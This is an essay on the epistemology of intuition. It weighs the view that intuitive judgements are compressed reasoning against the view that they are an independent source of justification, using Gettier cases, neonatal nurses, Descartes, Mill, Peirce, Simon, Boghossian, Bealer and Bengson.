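# Are Intuitive Judgements Compressed Reasoning or an Independent Source of Justification?

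## What the question asks and the terms it needs

An intuitive judgement, or intuition, is a judgement that comes to mind without conscious steps of reasoning. The word also covers the impression behind the judgement that something is true. People rely on intuitions in medicine, moral life and philosophy, often without being able to say how they arrived at them. Philosophers disagree about what makes intuitions reasonable to trust. On the compression view, intuitions are the results of reasoning or learning that is no longer visible, and they are justified only to the extent that the reasoning or learning was good. On the independent-source view, an intuition can justify a belief without drawing on the justification of any other belief, much as seeing a cup on the table can justify the belief that a cup is there.

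Philosophers once commonly defined knowledge as justified true belief. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, challenged that definition with an imagined case. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith deduces that whoever gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his own pocket without knowing it. Smith's belief is true and he has strong evidence for it, yet most readers immediately judge that it is not knowledge. Nagel (2007), in *Epistemic Intuitions*, describes this response as robust and widely shared.

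Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe nurses in neonatal intensive care units who judged that infants had sepsis, a life-threatening infection, before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first tell researchers how they made these judgements, but careful interviewing later brought out the cues they had used.

The moral example comes from Harman's *Ethics and observation* (1977). Someone rounds a corner and finds a group of youths pouring gasoline on a cat and setting it alight. Harman writes that "you do not need to figure anything out" to see that the act is wrong.

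All three judgements arrive quickly and without visible steps. A blood test can later correct the judgement about the infant, but there is no laboratory test for whether Smith knows or whether burning the cat was wrong.

### What counts as an intuition

Intuitions differ from other things that come to mind without reasoning, such as guesses and memories. A person who guesses that a coin will land heads has no impression that it will. An intuition includes such an impression, and Nagel remarks that it does not feel like the product of guessing or calculation. The date of a friend's birthday may come to mind instantly, but as something learned earlier, whereas the reader of Gettier's story may never have met the case before.

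Sense perception is a closer comparison. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who has measured them. Intuitions can be just as persistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) gives the example of paradoxes, sets of claims that each seem true but cannot all be true. A philosopher may, after long thought, reject the claim that removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something that is not a heap, yet the claim may still seem true. This is a good reason not to equate an intuition with a belief, and it is why many writers speak of a "seeming", a state in which something appears true to a person whether or not the person believes it. Intuition differs from perception in its input. Gettier's reader sees only print and reaches a verdict by considering what the print describes.

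The nurse's judgement is a borderline case. Some philosophers hold that training can change what a person literally perceives, so that an experienced nurse sees that a child is ill in roughly the way anyone sees that a tomato is red. The encyclopedia entry excludes such expert judgements partly for this reason. The broader definition used above includes them because the question of a hidden source matters at least as much for the nurse's judgements as for the philosopher's.

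A mere inclination to believe something does not count as an intuition. Someone driving home in heavy traffic may be inclined to accept a principle of set theory, in the sense that they would accept it if asked, while having no intuition about sets. George Bealer, who uses this example, takes an intuition to be a conscious episode. Timothy Williamson finds no such episode in his own case, only a conscious inclination to believe Gettier's verdict. The disagreement matters later because the view that seemings justify beliefs requires that seemings exist.

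### Justification, reasons and defeaters

Justification is what makes a belief reasonable to hold, whether or not it is true. Pryor's *Is There Non-Inferential Justification?* says that a person has justification to believe something when believing it would be epistemically appropriate, meaning appropriate given how likely it is to be true from that person's position. Gettier's argument requires that a justified belief can be false, since Smith is justified in believing that Jones will get the job although Jones will not get it.

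Being justified is also different from being able to show that one is justified. Pryor (2000) insists on this distinction in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, using Robert Audi's comparison with a small child, who can have a good character without being able to defend it against attack. If Pryor is right, the nurse's failure to explain her method does not by itself count against her judgement.

Justification is inferential when it rests on the justification of other beliefs, and non-inferential (also called immediate or basic) when it does not. Smith's belief about the ten coins is inferential. Malmgren (2018), in *Varieties of Inference?*, offers a rough test, which is to check whether removing the justification for one belief would remove the justification for the other, and then to check the reverse. In Smith's case the dependence runs one way. If he had no reason to think Jones would get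 the job, he would have no reason to think that the successful candidate has ten coins in his pocket. But if he had never counted the coins, he would lack a reason for that conclusion and could still have every reason to expect Jones to be hired.

Pryor suggests an example of a non-inferentially justified belief: the belief that there is something solid here, formed while pressing against a wall. The term "non-inferential" describes where the justification comes from and implies nothing about its strength. A non-inferentially justified belief can be mistaken, and it can require a good deal of background. For example, judging that Smith lacks knowledge requires the concept of knowledge, and acquiring that concept may have taken many other beliefs. The judgement can depend on those beliefs in this way without being justified by them.

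Nearly all justification is open to defeat. A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification of a belief. If the nurse learns that the infant's blood is clean, she has evidence that her judgement is false. If she learns instead that a faulty lamp makes every baby on the ward look grey, the infant may still be ill, but how the infant looks is no longer a reliable sign of illness. On Pryor's account, a belief can be open to both kinds of defeat and still be non-inferentially justified. The nurse must lack evidence that the lamps are faulty, but she does not need a justified belief that they are working.

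The later arguments also rely heavily on the distinction between having a good reason for a belief and holding the belief for that reason. The nurse might have noticed every relevant cue and yet believe that the infant is ill only because of a horoscope. She then has justification for the belief, but her believing is not justified, because it is not based on the cues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines basing as the relation between a belief and a reason for which the person holds it. A belief can have a cause without being based on a reason. *Epistemic Reasons II* contrasts Bobby, who expects to meet an old friend because a fortune cookie said so, with Jessie, whose brain lesion made some beliefs pop into her head. Bobby has a reason, though a poor one, while Jessie has none, even though the lesion explains why she believes what she does.

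It is hard to establish what an intuition is based on. The nurse cannot report which cues moved her, and theories of basing differ on whether that matters. If basing requires only the right sort of causation, cues she cannot name may still be her reasons. Some theories also require her to believe that the reason is a good one, and it is doubtful that cues she cannot name could meet that requirement.

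### Where a judgement came from and what supports it

The debate about intuition conflates the causal question of whether reasoning produced a judgement with the normative question of what justifies it. Psychologists can investigate the causal question with experiments, but experiments alone can't answer the normative one, because we also need a view about justification to say what a judgement's causal history implies about its justification.

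Even the causal question has more than two possible answers. An intuitive judgement might come from unconscious reasoning, or it might come from earlier training, with no reasoning at the time. Harman imagines a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber (a device that makes the paths of particles visible) and thinks "There goes a proton." The thought is immediate, but the physicist would not have had it without years of studying physics. Harman suggests that moral reactions may likewise reflect principles that a person holds unconsciously.

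If training is set aside for the moment, the two questions allow four combinations.

| Did reasoning produce the judgement? | Does its justification rest on other beliefs? | Example | Contested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Smith deduces that the successful candidate has ten coins in his pocket | No |
| No | No | A walker sees that there is a light ahead | Yes, by coherentists and sceptics |
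| No | Yes | A driver glances at the fuel gauge and at once thinks the tank is empty | In part |
| Yes | No | A law of logic comes to seem true after some reflection | Yes, heavily |

The walker's belief looks like the standard example of non-inferential justification. But coherentists, who hold that beliefs get their support from one another, would say that its justification depends on reasons to think one's eyes are reliable.

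In Pryor's example, a driver looks at a fuel gauge and believes that the tank is empty. Seeing the needle isn't enough to justify this belief, because the justification also depends on what the gauge reads. Pryor holds that this is so even if the driver forms the belief spontaneously, without first thinking about the gauge. The speed of a judgement therefore doesn't show how its justification is structured. It is still disputed whether the driver's spontaneous belief is inferentially justified. On the standard conception, as Malmgren sets it out, the belief would have to be based on a justified belief about the gauge, which the driver may not have formed.

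Bealer's logic example is one of De Morgan's laws, which states that "not both A and B" is equivalent to "not A, or not B". At first, the law seems neither true nor false to many people. After they think for a moment, it just seems true. A defender of the independent-source view can say that the thinking helped them understand the law, and that its seeming true now justifies belief in it. A defender of the compression view will reply that the thinking was a short proof, and that the proof justifies the belief.

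The same dispute arises over Gettier's verdict, where the thinking is hidden. In *Intuitions as Inferential Judgments*, Balcerak Jackson (2018) says the orthodox position in philosophy is that intuitions, like perception, give non-inferential justification. Balcerak Jackson argues that this is wrong for thought experiments, where intuitions result from inference and are justified inferentially, if at all. Malmgren doubts that every such judgement fits neatly into one class or the other.

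The two main views are therefore not exact opposites. The compression view makes both a causal claim and a normative one, while the independent-source view makes only a normative claim. Defenders of the independent-source view could accept that hidden reasoning produces every intuition. A psychologist who found such reasoning would confirm the compression view's causal claim, but its normative claim would still need an argument.

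### Whether the believer needs access to the justification

Philosophers also disagree about whether a justified believer must be able to tell what the justification is. Many internalists think so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, their key idea is that the person is, or can be, aware of the basis of the belief. But Gertler (2015), in *Internalism, Externalism, and Accessibilism*, notes that "internalism" also names the view that justification depends only on factors within the thinker. Unconscious reasoning is such a factor, even though the thinker cannot access it. Externalists reject the access requirement. Reliabilists, for instance, hold that a belief is justified when the process that produced it tends to give true beliefs. *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* describes bar patrons who come to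 believe that the bar sells hot pretzels because of subliminal messages they never notice; if a patron responds to such messages reliably, it is plausible to credit that patron with knowledge. A strict access requirement is a problem for the compression view, which locates the justification in reasoning the person cannot access. It is less of a problem for the independent-source view, because a seeming is conscious. Williamson describes Paul Boghossian's theory as built on this idea, with sensory seemings supporting perceptual beliefs and intellectual seemings supporting moral ones.

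### Two senses of "independent"

Calling an intuition an independent source of justification can mean two things. It can mean that the intuition's justification does not rest on the justification of other beliefs, which this report calls independent footing. It can also mean that the intuition adds evidence to an argument someone already has, which the report calls independent weight. The independent-source view is a claim about footing. In practice, people often want to know about weight. They have an argument for a conclusion, and they want to know whether the conclusion is any more likely given that it also seems true to someone.

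In a version of the nurse example with invented numbers, a doctor reasons from an infant's chart to a 20% chance of sepsis. Among infants with charts like this one, the nurse raises the alarm for 60% of those who are infected and 10% of those who are not. Out of a hundred such infants, she will flag 12 of the 20 infected and 8 of the 80 uninfected, so an alarm raises the chance of sepsis from 20% to 60%. But if she is responding only to what is in the chart, then however sure she feels, her alarm is equally common among infected and uninfected infants with that chart, and the chance stays at 20%.

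None of this depends on footing. If the compression view is right, the nurse's judgement rests entirely on what she has learned about sick infants, but it still has a great deal of weight because she responds to signs that are not on the chart. A judgement can also have independent footing and add no weight. A philosopher may rehearse an argument until its conclusion seems obvious, and even if that seeming has independent footing, anyone who adds it to the argument as further evidence is counting the argument twice. As a real example, Nagel mentions that professional linguists' sense of which sentences are grammatical drifts towards their own theories, so they need to check those theories against the judgements of people who have no theory. A judgement that conflicts with a person's own theory is more reassuring. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Theaetetus defines knowledge as true belief, but when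 he hears of a jury that a lawyer charms into a correct verdict, he grants at once that the jurors do not know. Whatever produced that judgement, he was not deliberately applying his own definition.

Pryor allows that a belief may be justified both immediately and by argument, with either sufficient on its own. William Alston notes that immediate support and support from other beliefs may also each be too weak for knowledge alone but strong enough together. Gettier's text is compatible with either arrangement. He says it is clear that Smith does not know, and in the same sentence he gives a reason. Smith's belief is true because of the coins in Smith's own pocket, but Smith was relying on a count of the coins in Jones's.

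## The view that intuitions are compressed reasoning

The compression view starts from an experience most people have had. They work through an argument, go over it again, and then find the conclusion obvious without the steps. If conscious reasoning can turn into an intuition in this way, then intuitions whose origin nobody remembers may also come from reasoning.

### From a chain of steps to a single glance

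René Descartes distinguished intuition from deduction in *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, an unfinished treatise that he probably wrote in the 1620s. He used "intuition" narrowly, for what a clear and attentive mind grasps so easily that no room for doubt remains, such as the fact that a triangle has just three sides. He used "deduction" for drawing a necessary conclusion from things known with certainty, one step after another. Nobody sees all the steps of a long deduction at once, so the certainty of its conclusion comes partly from the thinker's memory of having checked each one.

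In Rule VII, Descartes offers a remedy for weak memory. Suppose someone has learnt separately how A relates to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, but does not yet see how A relates to E. Descartes advises running through the relations repeatedly, grasping each one while passing to the next, until one hardly relies on memory and seems "to have a simultaneous intuition of the whole". To use invented numbers, suppose A is twice B, B is three times C, C is half of D, and D is four times E. A beginner multiplies step by step and finds that A is twelve times E. After enough practice, "twelve" comes to mind when the beginner thinks of A and E.

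In Rule XI, Descartes says that whether a very fast deduction counts as one intuition depends on how complicated it is. An intuition must be clear and present all at once. The activity of deducing takes time, so it never qualifies, but a finished deduction counts as something intuited if it is simple enough for the mind to hold whole. A complicated deduction still depends on memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Method* (2020) adds that one act of intuition can take in only a limited number of relations, however often the thinker rehearses them.

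This answer leaves a difficulty, because the practised learner may not be able to tell whether she has all four relations in view and sees that they yield twelve, or has forgotten them and says "twelve" out of habit. If she misremembers one relation and takes C to be twice D, she will rehearse her way to forty-eight, and that answer will look just as obvious as twelve would have. Repetition makes an answer look obvious without correcting a bad link. Descartes warns that the least oversight breaks the chain and destroys the certainty of the conclusion. The compression theorist likewise holds that an intuition is only as good as the slow reasoning it replaced.

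Descartes did not hold the compression view. Gaukroger, in *Cartesian Logic*, observes that in the limiting case Descartes's deduction tends towards intuition, which is Descartes's model for all reasoning. Ian Hacking went further, reading Descartes as giving deduction no real role in knowledge, but Gaukroger thinks this reading draws on a mistaken link with Descartes's theology. On either reading, intuition comes first. Descartes says that even to infer that 2 and 2 come to the same as 3 and 1, a person must intuit that each sum makes 4 and that the conclusion follows. So he explains how we can come to reach remote conclusions quickly, but intuition still supplies the starting points and every step from them to the conclusion.

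### Inference too fast to notice

Descartes's learner remembers practising, but Mill, in *A System of Logic*, considered inferences that people never notice making. He divided truths into those people know directly, by intuition or consciousness, and those they infer from other truths, and he pointed out that people mix up the two. The result of "a very rapid inference" may seem to be grasped intuitively.

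Mill's example is seeing how far away something is. He says the eye receives at most a surface of various colours, so people have to infer distance. They base the estimate partly on muscular sensations as the eye adjusts its focus, and partly on comparing an object's present size and colour with how the same or similar objects looked close at hand. People learn to make this inference and get better at it with experience. In familiar cases they make it so fast that distance seems as directly visible as colour.

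The example is a good one for the compression view because it shows how a seemingly direct judgement can inherit the faults of its source. Distant hills usually look faint. In unusually clear air they do not, and a walker may judge that a mountain is much closer than it is. Nothing in the experience warns the walker that the judgement relied on faintness. Someone who knows about clear air has a defeater for the judgement, and that makes sense only if faintness was helping to support it. (Henry Sidgwick later warned moral philosophers about half-unconscious reasoning of a similar kind.)

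Mill can show that experience improves judgements of distance and that these judgements vary with cues such as size and faintness. But he cannot observe the rapid comparison he describes, since by his own account people make it unconsciously. Experience might instead have trained the visual system to respond to faintness without any comparison, conscious or unconscious. The walker would make the same mistake either way, so the mistake cannot show which account is right. The example does show that a judgement can seem immediate and still depend on a great deal of learning.

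### Peirce's case against intuitions

Charles Sanders Peirce, the American founder of pragmatism, thought that Mill's kind of mistake had no limit. His 1868 paper *Questions Concerning Certain Faculties Claimed for Man* defines an intuition as a cognition not determined by any previous cognition of the same object. He called this nearly the same as a "premiss not itself a conclusion". A quick judgement with hidden premises is therefore not an intuition in his sense, even if it feels like one.

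Peirce first asked whether people can tell, just by attending to a cognition, that it is an intuition. The only evidence that they can is their feeling that they can, but that feeling might come from education or old associations. A person could rule this out only if they could already recognise intuitions. He then gave examples of people getting this wrong. Medieval thinkers treated the credibility of authorities as an ultimate premise, and they thought Berengarius impious for saying that authority must rest on reason. A conjuror talks as if two solid rings were separate, though they were linked all along, then hands them to a spectator, who would almost swear to having seen him join them. Children say that they always knew their mother tongue.

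In his neatest case, which readers can try, two coins lie on a sheet of white paper. The reader covers the left eye and looks steadily at the left-hand coin while sliding the other towards it. At one point the moving coin vanishes, because its image falls on a part of the retina that cannot detect light. Yet nobody who closes one eye notices a hole in the scene, even after a lifetime of looking, because the mind fills the gap.

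These cases show that no reliable inner mark separates what is given from what is inferred. Peirce says that people have "no infallible power" of telling premises from conclusions, which leaves open that they often get it right. The independent-source view is compatible with this argument, because a belief can have non-inferential justification even if the believer cannot tell that it does. Pryor's distinction between being justified and showing that one is justified allows for this. But defenders of intuition can no longer argue that a judgement needs no support from other beliefs because it feels as if it has none.

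In his second step, Peirce denied that there are any intuitions. If nobody can recognise an intuition by inspection, the claim that one exists has to be a hypothesis that explains something. But Peirce argued that a cognition can be explained only by earlier cognitions that determined it. Calling a cognition an intuition supposes that it has no such explanation, and he thought a hypothesis that makes its subject inexplicable can never be justified. This step is weaker than the first. A physiologist can explain why someone sees red by describing light, the retina and the brain, without citing an earlier thought about anything red. Peirce needs the claim that only a cognition can explain a cognition, and readers who do not share his general theory of knowledge have little reason to grant it.

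### The regress of premises

An obvious objection to the claim that every cognition comes from earlier ones is that it seems there must be a first one. Reasoning needs premises, and if a thinker reasoned to those premises too, that reasoning needed premises of its own, and so on without end.

Mill accepted that we know some things without inferring them. We could never reach any knowledge by reasoning, he wrote, "unless something could be known antecedently to all reasoning". His examples are modest: that I am hungry today, or that I was vexed yesterday. But he thought many apparent intuitions were actually inferred.

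Peirce rejected the idea of a first premise and illustrated his view with a triangle, point downwards, being lowered gradually into water. At each moment the surface of the water draws a horizontal line across the triangle. Each line stands for a cognition, and its length stands for how lively the consciousness in it is. The point at the bottom has no length and stands for the object outside the mind. Each line follows from shorter lines below it. No line came first, because before the line at height *a* above the point there was one at half that height, before that one at a quarter, and so on. If the triangle sinks steadily and the water reaches height *a* after one second, all these infinitely many lines appeared within that second. So the process can have a beginning without a first member, just as there is no smallest number greater than zero.

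The mathematics is right. The fact that someone's thinking about an object began at some time does not imply that there was a first thought about it. But the reply depends on treating thinking as infinitely divisible, and ordinary judgements are not like that. Someone who reasons from rain to wet streets has a few thoughts, each of which takes some time. Peirce could say that a continuous process of dawning awareness lies below the level of judgements, and perhaps one does, but it is hard to see ever thinner slices of that process as premises from which anyone concludes anything.

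A more serious problem is that the picture concerns how cognitions arise, while the objection also concerns how they come to be justified. Suppose every line in the triangle is justified if and only if the lines below it are. This condition is met if all the lines are justified, but also if none are. An endless series can pass justification along, but nothing in the series explains why there is any to pass along. If Peirce says that contact with the object at the point of the triangle supplies it, he accepts a source of justification that is not another belief, which is roughly the independent-source view. He gives a different account of support in *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities*, also from 1868, where he compares good reasoning to a cable of many slender fibres rather than a chain, but the triangle does not establish that account.

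So Mill's version is the one to defend. The regress argument shows at most that some beliefs are justified without inference, not that Gettier's verdict or a judgement about a burning cat is among them. A compression theorist can therefore accept that sensations and feelings stop the regress and still treat almost everything philosophers call intuition as derived.

### Frozen analysis

The economist Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence research, gave the compression view its best-known modern statement. In 1987 he described managers' intuitions as analyses "frozen into habit", which let them respond quickly when they recognise a familiar kind of situation. In his view, intuitive and analytic thinking are the same kind of thinking and follow the same logic, but intuition works below consciousness. With Michael Prietula he wrote in 1989 that intuition grows out of experiences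 that once called for analytical steps. A doctor who used to work through a list of symptoms comes to recognise the illness, much as a chess player recognises a position.

Simon's account differs from Descartes's in what gets compressed. Descartes's learner rehearses one chain of reasoning until its conclusion comes quickly. Simon's doctor has reasoned about many earlier patients and now recognises a new patient's condition without reasoning through the case. Her judgement is good if the earlier reasoning was good and the new patient resembles the earlier ones in the ways that matter. The proof about A and E remains sound as long as its premises stay true, but the doctor's frozen analysis can become out of date when she moves to a hospital with different patients.

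Not all recognition began as analysis. Simon compared intuition to recognising a friend's face. Peirce had made the same comparison earlier, remarking that people recognise friends by appearances they cannot describe. He thought that when reasoning is easy and natural, its premises "sink into insignificance and oblivion". But most people learn a friend's face by seeing it often, without ever reasoning from its features. The neonatal nurses may have learnt in a similar way, since a nurse can respond to a baby's colour without ever having reasoned from colour to infection.

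This is why defenders of the compression view have to say "reasoning or learning". The wider wording makes their causal claim much more plausible, but it makes their claim about justification harder to state, because a conclusion inherits justification from premises that the thinker believes, and learning by exposure may leave no such premises. If the nurse's judgement is only as good as her training, that may be because the training made her reliable, and a reliabilist would give that explanation without mentioning any inference.

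### Inclinations from background theory

In *Is intuition best treated as a sui generis mental state*, an essay written during a master's degree, Kelsall argues that intuitions are inclinations to believe, produced by unconscious reasoning from a person's background beliefs and theories. The main evidence is that intuitions often change when beliefs do. In the hollow-mask illusion, by contrast, the inside of a mask looks like a face that bulges outwards even to people who know the truth. According to research that Kelsall takes from Alison Gopnik and Eric Schwitzgebel, most three-year-olds find it intuitive that all beliefs are true, but lose this intuition as they learn about the world. Kelsall also stopped finding it intuitive that knowledge is justified true belief after thinking about Gettier's cases.

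George Bealer's report about sets counts against the view that intuitions are inclinations to believe. The naive comprehension axiom states that for any condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. Bertrand Russell showed that this leads to a contradiction, using the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Bealer knows this and says that he has no inclination to believe the axiom, yet it still seems true to him. Kelsall replies that Bealer has confused rejecting an inclination with getting rid of it. In Kelsall's view, Bealer consciously rejects the axiom, but the background theory used in his unconscious reasoning has not changed enough to remove the inclination.

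The reply is coherent, but it makes the account hard to test. Kelsall says that the background theory changed when an intuition disappears, and that it did not change enough when an intuition survives. Without some separate way of finding out what the background theory contains, no case could count against the account. Kelsall also considers another reading of the evidence from changing intuitions, on which people come to see the matter more clearly. Someone who glances out of a window may see a bird and, on looking again, see a balloon. A child who gives up the idea that all beliefs are true may have gone through a similar change. Kelsall calls the two readings about equally plausible and prefers the inclination view because it needs no special mental state. Even if that is right, a belief can influence an intuition without serving as a premise for it. For example, learning what a set is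 changes what seems true about sets by changing what one understands.

### Verdicts on thought experiments

Magdalena Balcerak Jackson's thesis that people infer their verdicts on thought experiments is narrower and easier to test. Gettier's story is a good case to try it on. Malmgren imagines Bertrand, who reads a description of a Gettier case that leaves out the answer. He judges, almost without reflection, that Smith has a justified true belief but not knowledge, and he cannot say how he reached that judgement.

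There are good reasons to call this an inference. Bertrand's verdict passes Malmgren's test for one-way dependence, because it would lose its support if he lost his reason to think that Smith had counted Jones's coins, but not the other way round. The verdict also changes with the details, as a conclusion changes with its premises. If the president truthfully tells Smith that Smith will get the job, and Smith counts his own coins, most readers will say that he knows. Bertrand resembles another of Malmgren's characters, Peggy, whose field assistant calls out the crown stripe and wingspan of a passing bird. Peggy names the species at once, but it would be odd to deny that the crown stripe was part of her reason.

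The difficulty is to say what the argument is. The standard conception that Malmgren sets out requires the thinker to have justified beliefs in all the premises. Peggy may well have them, since field guides list crown stripes. But Bertrand needs a premise that connects the facts about the coins to a lack of knowledge, perhaps that a belief is not knowledge if it is true only by luck, and he may never have thought of this principle. Worse, philosophers who accept it usually do so because of their verdicts on cases like Smith's, in which case the principle cannot be what first supports those verdicts. Irikefe (2022) makes the related complaint that treating such verdicts as the conclusions of arguments demands too much evidence from the people who make them.

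A compression theorist can respond in two ways. The first is to say that Bertrand already had tacit justification for the principle from years of judging who knew what in ordinary life. But each of those judgements was itself a verdict on a case, so the same question arises about how he justified the first of them. The second is to treat the principle as a rule that Bertrand follows without believing it, rather than as a premise. Malmgren notes that the same argument can often be represented with more of its content in the premises or more in the rule. This seems the better answer, and it preserves part of Balcerak Jackson's thesis, because the verdict still rests on beliefs about Smith and the coins. But Bertrand now gets from those beliefs to "he doesn't know" by using a skill that none of his beliefs justifies. Moral verdicts have the same structure. In Malmgren's example, Mae reads that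 some prisoners were tortured and judges that they were wronged. Her judgement rests on the belief that they were tortured. The two sides dispute whether it also rests on a belief about torture in general.

### Whether a hidden process can be inference

All these versions assume that an unconscious process can be inference. Paul Boghossian has done the most to challenge that assumption. Under his taking condition, a person who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw it because of that.

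The condition is needed because one thought can cause another without being a reason for it. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, describes a depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, goes on to think that there is much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second, and does so because of what it is about. But he has not inferred the second from the first, and it would be silly to criticise him for arguing badly. When someone infers a conclusion, in the sense epistemologists need, the premises become their basis for it. Others can assess that basis as good or bad and hold the thinker responsible for it. Boghossian thinks that the computations of the visual system and of machines are not inferences in this sense.

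If he is right, Mill's leading example is not an example of inference. Gettier's verdict may not be one either. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, borrows Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic "System 1" and slow, effortful "System 2" thinking. His examples of System 1 thinking include detecting that one object is farther away than another and responding to a thought experiment with an intuitive verdict. He then limits his subject to reasoning of "System 1.5 and up". His model for System 1.5 is a person who wakes, remembers that it rained, and concludes that the streets are wet.

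But Gettier's verdict is hard to distinguish from the thought about the wet streets, which also comes quickly, with no conscious step of taking the rain to support it. Boghossian says that the taking is tacit, as when a long-term plan guides someone who is not thinking about it. Bertrand could have a tacit taking too. He is considering whether Smith knows. If someone asks him why Smith doesn't, he will probably mention the coins, and if he learns that he misread the story, he will withdraw the verdict. The depressive would do nothing comparable. Bertrand therefore looks much more like the person thinking about wet streets than like an eye adjusting its focus. The nurse is a harder case, since she could not at first name the cues she is supposed to have taken as support.

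Other philosophers reject the taking condition altogether. Wright (2012), commenting on Boghossian, does so by comparing inference with rational action. A pedestrian who steps back from the kerb as a lorry approaches, for instance, acts for a reason, and need not first judge that lorries are a reason to step back. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, grants that the condition is coherent but argues that it cannot plausibly explain all the inferential knowledge that people ordinarily credit themselves with. Mark Richard, whose proposal Boghossian discusses, describes a man who changes a bulb, finds that the light will not go on, and at once thinks that he has probably pulled out a wire. A quick process that he cannot observe produced the thought, but Richard still holds him responsible for it because he can accept it, reject it or check it.

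Richard's idea suits the compression view well, since people can usually check their intuitions even when they cannot watch them form. But it does not fully answer the depressive's case, because he can also check whether people are suffering, and his association is still not an inference. Something must distinguish inference from association, and a disposition to give up the conclusion when the premise fails, like Bertrand's, is a more promising candidate than an explicit judgement of support. An observer could also test for it.

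### Simple truths of logic

Some intuitions seem too basic to be compressed reasoning. One example is the intuition that "the streets are wet" follows from "it rained" and "if it rained, the streets are wet", a form of argument called modus ponens. Hardly anyone has reasoned their way to the view that modus ponens is valid, and it is hard to see how they could, because the steps of a proof would generally use modus ponens or something equally basic.

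A compression theorist might suggest that children learn such laws very early by generalising from experience, instead of by proving them. But to learn from experience that a generalisation is false, a child must treat a counterexample as ruling it out, which already takes some logic. The theorist could fall back on Peirce's view that people who believe the premises of a syllogism become ready to act on its conclusion, so something "equivalent to the syllogistic process" takes place in the organism. This may well be true, and it explains how people come to reason in accordance with a law, but it doesn't supply premises for believing the law.

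Boghossian's own theory also relies on intuition, which he uses to stop a regress. If every inference requires the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion, and thinkers reach each such taking by a further inference, then no inference can ever start. This regress is related to the one in Lewis Carroll's story of the tortoise. On Boghossian's view, a thinker takes the premises of modus ponens to support its conclusion because of a vivid intellectual impression that whenever such premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The strictest current account of inference thus gives intuition the same role in each step of an inference that Descartes gave it. Philosophers who drop the taking condition do not need this impression to explain inference, but they still have to explain what makes it reasonable to believe that modus ponens is valid.

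The compression theorist can concede these few cases and still hold that other intuitions are compressed reasoning, as Mill made exceptions for hunger and vexation. But the theorist must then explain why the impression that modus ponens is valid can justify a belief without any premises behind it, while the impression that Smith does not know cannot. The explanation cannot be that the second impression feels more like a conclusion, because Peirce's examples of the coins and rings show that such feelings are poor evidence.

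## The view that intuition is a source of justification in its own right

Defenders of the independent-source view treat modus ponens and Gettier's verdict alike. Each seems true to a person who considers it, and on their view this gives the person some justification for believing it, even without premises. They therefore don't have to explain why one impression justifies a belief and the other does not, but they still have to explain what it is for something to seem true and why that should justify a belief. Most of them begin this explanation with visual perception.

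### The comparison with perception

A straight stick half in water looks bent even to a physicist who is sure it is straight. Claims we reject can also go on seeming true, as the claim about the heap of sand does. Many people find "The boy the man the girl saw chased fled" ungrammatical, though it is grammatical. (The girl saw a man, the man chased a boy, and the boy fled.) In the doctoral thesis *Intuition*, Koksvik (2011) takes such cases to show that intuitions are not beliefs. Someone who believed both a claim and its opposite could be criticized as irrational, but nobody is irrational just because a claim they reject still seems true to them.

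Defenders compare intuitions to perceptual appearances to explain where justification can begin. A straight stick half under water looks bent, and this appearance gives someone who has never heard of refraction a reason to believe that the stick is bent. Unlike the belief, the appearance can't be justified or unjustified. If an intuition is the same sort of state, it can justify a belief without needing any justification itself.

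In *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy*, Bealer (1998) describes intuitions as intellectual seemings and counts only impressions that something must be so. People expect a house to fall if someone digs away the ground beneath it, but they can conceive of the house staying up. It therefore doesn't seem to them that the house must fall, and Bealer does not count their expectation as an intuition. He would not count the neonatal nurse's alarm either. His version of the independent-source view covers logic, mathematics and philosophical verdicts, so a compression theorist could be right about the nurse without contradicting it.

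Bealer also argues that an intuition is not a stored belief coming to mind. Since studying the paradoxes, he has believed that the naive comprehension axiom and the rules of classical logic cannot all hold. If intuitions were stored beliefs, it should seem to him that they can't all hold, but it still seems to him that they do. In other cases there is no stored belief to recall. When students with no training in logic hear the sentence "Necessarily, the number of planets is greater than seven", the good ones see after some thought that it has two readings. It is true if it means that the number eight (nine when Bealer wrote) must be greater than seven, and false if it means that there had to be more than seven planets. These cases do not rule out the compression view, because unconscious reasoning can produce new conclusions just as conscious reasoning can, and Bealer accepts that some nonconscious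 mechanism may help to produce intuitions.

Bengson (2015), in *The Intellectual Given*, says that in both intuitions and perceptual experiences, it strikes the person that things are so. He calls this presentation. A belief that it will rain represents its content as true, unlike a hope that it will rain, but presentation involves something more. Someone who is *under the impression* that a shop is shut merely believes it, whereas someone who *has the impression* that it is shut is struck by its being so. In Bengson's telling, the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan saw a taxi numbered 1729 and was struck at once that this is the smallest number that is a sum of two cubes in two ways (1 + 1728 and 729 + 1000). Most other people who believe this have read it somewhere rather than been struck by it.

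A presentation, as Bengson describes it, comes to a person unbidden and can be vivid or hazy. The person does not consciously form it from other mental states, though unconscious computation may have caused it. Bengson's view is therefore compatible with hidden processing behind Gettier's verdict. In *Intuition in Philosophical Inquiry*, Bengson gives another reason to doubt that inference justifies such verdicts. People hold some of them with great confidence, even against their earlier views, and often cannot find independent considerations that would support so much confidence. A compression theorist can answer that the missing support may lie in learning these people have forgotten, or that they are too confident.

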